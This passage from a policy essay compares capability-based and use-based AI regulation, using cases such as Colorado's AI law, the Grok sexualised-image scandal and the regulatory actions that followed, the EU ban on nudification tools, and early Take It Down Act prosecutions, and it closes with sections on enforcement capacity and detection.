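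Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024 that required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it while asking legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump criticised the law by name in his order against state AI rules. In May 2026, before the original took effect, legislators replaced it with a narrower law, due to start in January 2027, that mostly requires companies to notify people and explain decisions that go against them.

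### Grok and the sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on Elon Musk's social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress someone in a photograph. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to estimates in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

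Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case the next day (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026)). Ofcom reported that within three days X said it had restricted Grok. The European Commission began an investigation on 26 January under an EU law that makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)).

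The restrictions were incomplete. Grok still made sexualised images when Reuters tested it, even after users said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such images were still on the service.

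Neither the British nor the European investigation of Grok has produced a decision. In October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and complaints, after X fixed a gap in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February it had concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. It could therefore pursue X for spreading the images but not xAI for supplying the model that made them.

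The Commission's previous case against X suggests the likely pace of enforcement. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million two years later for matters unrelated to Grok (Bellissens, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X then had to change its practices, and MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's plan for doing so in July 2026.

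European law also relies on companies to assess their own risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

xAI had not lost control of its technology. It hosted the model, the images appeared in public on a platform with the same owner, and it could change what Grok would produce within days. It had the power to stop the use but made little effort to do so until governments and the public objected. In this respect it resembles NSO, which seldom looked for customers who abused Pegasus. A rule on use can help in such a case by giving the developer a reason to use the control it already has.

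### A ban on the tool as well as the use

The EU responded by adding to its list of banned practices. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may supply or use AI to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

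The EU's ban on nudification apps is partly a rule about capability. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), it covers systems sold for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. A developer can therefore break the rule because of what its model can do, even if it never intended that use. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had finished enforcing the existing ones. Still, the earlier rules dealt mainly with the spread of such images, while the new one also covers the companies whose tools make them.

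Minnesota passed its own ban on this technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for xAI or the apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. If the court agrees, Minnesota will have lost time it could have spent on a narrower law.

### The Take It Down Act

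In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

The first conviction under the Take It Down Act came on 7 April 2026, less than 11 months after Trump signed it. James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty to harassing at least six women with real and AI-generated sexual images, and to making obscene images of children (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). He received 15 years in prison (404 Media, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Most of that sentence must be for his other crimes, because the new offence carries at most two years if the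 victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone. If one developer had closed his account, he could have switched to another platform within minutes. Police caught him because he sent the pictures to his victims and one of them reported it.

Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* reports that prosecutors had charged two more men by July 2026. One man's page of fake videos of famous women had received at least 2.1 million visits. The FBI identified him by comparing his profile picture with driving licence records. The government also seized two websites after a tip from Italy, and French police arrested a man in Nice who had allegedly helped run them.

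Prosecutions on this scale can't keep up with a tool that produces 200,000 images a day. Dean Ball raised this difficulty with his example of 10,000 frauds. Beck thinks the law works well against the most prolific offenders but is unsure how much it will do about a student who makes a few pictures of a classmate.

The FTC enforces the duty on platforms. The day after that duty began, it sent warning letters to a dozen companies that sold "nudify" tools (Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). It threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Because the Act does not ban the tools, the FTC instead accused the companies of giving victims no way to request removal. A company could in principle comply by adding a form to its website. The FTC relies on victims to report platforms that ignore their requests (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate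 images*, 2026). It stated that the letters were not formal findings, and there is no public record yet of a fine.

### Uses that the rules leave out

Most of these rules don't apply to the uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. The AI Act exempts military and national security systems, European privacy law doesn't cover national security, and the Illinois law exempts contractors while they work for state and local agencies. The FTC regulates businesses, so it has no authority over how the Pentagon uses a model.

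A data broker that tracked protesters and sold the results might break several of these rules. An intelligence agency that tracked them itself would be bound only by constitutional law and the rules on intelligence work, which have large gaps for purchased data. Governments grant these exemptions partly because a consumer agency can't easily review secret operations. But with the exemptions in place, even excellent enforcement of the existing rules would do little to limit autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by the state.

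Some capability-based rules reach slightly further. Under the AI Act, a developer with a general-purpose model on the European market has duties, such as assessing the model's dangers, even if an army is among its customers. Those duties don't limit what the army does with the model.

### The two records side by side

| Rule | Kind | First penalty | What offenders paid | Did the conduct stop? | Did the rule last? |
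|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 2022 | Capability | About three years, for AI chips | Large fines, mostly over other exports | No, but they probably slowed Chinese developers | Yes, with repeated changes |
| US export control on weights, 2025 | Capability | None | Nothing | Never tested | No, dropped within four months |
| California's SB 53, 2026 | Capability | None known in 11 months | Nothing known | Too early to tell | So far |
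| EU duties on general-purpose models, 2025 | Capability | None in four months of enforcement | Nothing | Too early to tell | So far |
| EU banned practices, 2025 | Use | None known in 22 months | Nothing known | Unknown | Yes, and lawmakers extended them |
| European privacy law, against Clearview | Use | About two years after exposure | Apparently none of €96 million | No, the database grew | Yes |
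| Illinois biometric law, against Clearview | Use | Settlement about two years after exposure | A claim on 23% of the company | Partly | Yes, with lower damages since 2024 |
| FTC order against Rite Aid, 2023 | Use | Over three years after exposure | Nothing | Yes, before the order | Yes, but the shops closed |
| New York City's hiring law, 2023 | Use | None known by the 2025 audit | Nothing known | Apparently not | Yes |
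| Colorado's AI law, 2024 | Use | Never took effect | Nothing | Never tested | No, legislators replaced it |
| British and EU platform rules, on Grok | Use | None after 10 to 11 months | Nothing | Partly | So far |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Use | 11 months, to a conviction | A prison sentence, no known fine | Yes, for that offender | So far |

The use-based rules have produced more penalties, but many came from laws much older than today's AI. Among the new use-based rules, only the Take It Down Act has had a clear result within a year.

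### Who notices a violation

Prosecutors took three years to win their first cases over AI chips, although a capability-based rule should in principle find problems sooner than a use-based one. An official can check a chip's specifications or a developer's training compute before anyone is harmed. The few companies that train models above a threshold are also easy to identify.

Use-based rules have worked fastest when victims could see what had happened to them. The women Strahler harassed knew at once, and millions of people saw what Grok was producing. The job applicants in New York and the shoppers at Rite Aid didn't know that software had judged them, and those violations went on for years. The protest-tracking project would probably be hard to detect too, because the people in the location records would never learn that anyone had looked.

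### Violators in other countries

Authorities have struggled with violators abroad under both kinds of rule. European regulators could not make Clearview pay, and American officials could not trace chips through a series of front companies. Authorities have done better when they controlled either the violator or something the violator needed. Sweden could punish its own police, and American officials could seize the web addresses of sites run from elsewhere. Chip controls give American officials more of this leverage, because Nvidia is an American company and there are few good alternatives to its chips.

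The capability-based approach therefore has a much longer reach for hardware than for published weights.

### The burden on harmless activity

A capability-based rule applies to people who have done nothing wrong. A university abroad may need a licence to buy chips for weather forecasting, and every customer lost access to Fable 5 under the order of June 2026. Compute thresholds are less burdensome, since they impose paperwork only on a small number of very large companies.

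Rules on use can burden more organisations in total. New York's law applies to any employer in the city that relies on hiring software, and Colorado's original law would have covered small firms that had bought an ordinary product without knowing how it worked. The burden on these firms was one of the main reasons legislators kept postponing the Colorado law. Punishing people after they do harm, as the Take It Down Act does, puts very little burden on innocent users but comes too late to protect the victim.

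### Political reversal

Presidents have changed the capability-based rules more often than the use-based ones, because the chip controls, the export control on model weights and Biden's reporting order all came from executive orders or agency regulations, which a new administration can rewrite without Congress.

New laws on use have also had setbacks, as Colorado and the high-risk duties show. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. The older laws have lasted much better. In 2024 Illinois reduced the damages companies may owe under its biometric law but kept the duty to get consent.

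What a rule covers seems to matter too. The European package that postponed the high-risk duties also added the ban on intimate images. Few politicians want to defend a tool that makes fake nude images of schoolchildren, but many will listen to a business that complains about audits. Even so, Vergnolle reports "intense pressure from the US administration" on European regulators to enforce their platform law less, and Nolan (2026), in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*, wrote in January that Ofcom's case could start a free-speech dispute with the United States. A popular rule can therefore stay in law while foreign governments discourage its enforcement.

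### Weak rules and weak enforcers

The table alone doesn't show which of the two designs works better, because how effective a rule looks can depend on who enforces it. In New York, two sets of officials examined the same 32 companies under the same law, and one found 17 times as many potential violations as the other.

Texas passed a biometric privacy law in 2009 that closely resembles the one in Illinois, but only the Texas attorney general can sue under it, and none did for 13 years. In Illinois, ordinary people sued Facebook over the software that recognised faces in their photos, and the company agreed to pay $650 million. Facebook shut the system down in 2021 and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. In 2022, a more active Texas attorney general sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, under a law that had hardly changed since 2009, and in 2024 Meta agreed to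 pay the state $1.4 billion.

Enforcement also depends on money and staff. The EU unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people when the Commission's new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Even a perfectly designed threshold won't achieve much if the enforcer can examine only a few models a year.

Several of these rules are too new to judge. The EU has had enforcement powers over developers for four months, its ban on intimate images is a few days old, and New York's RAISE Act hasn't taken effect. The lack of fines under SB 53 is also weak evidence, since few companies fall under it and most of them already published safety plans. The evidence against New York City's hiring law is stronger, because auditors looked for violations and found them.

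### What each kind of rule needs from the other

Enforcing a use-based rule requires someone who can see the use. For a hosted model, that is often the developer, so its monitoring matters even when the law sets the limits. Once people run a model on their own machines, the authorities have to rely on victims, journalists or the platforms where the results appear. That worked for Strahler's pictures, which he wanted people to see, but it would work badly for a surveillance project whose operators keep the results to themselves.

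A rule that limits capability has to be justified by the likely uses of that capability. The United States limits chip exports to China because of what the Chinese army and security services might do with the chips. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data than for other models because officials feared biological weapons. Without a convincing account of the harmful use, a government will find it hard to defend a limit on capability against companies that lose sales because of it.

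Lawmakers can also write a rule on capability that makes a rule on use enforceable. For example, they could require developers of the most capable models to keep records of high-risk customers or retain a way to withdraw access. Europe's ban on intimate images similarly requires reasonable safeguards in the tool and punishes the person who misuses it. Such requirements would help least with models that have published weights or run on closed government networks.
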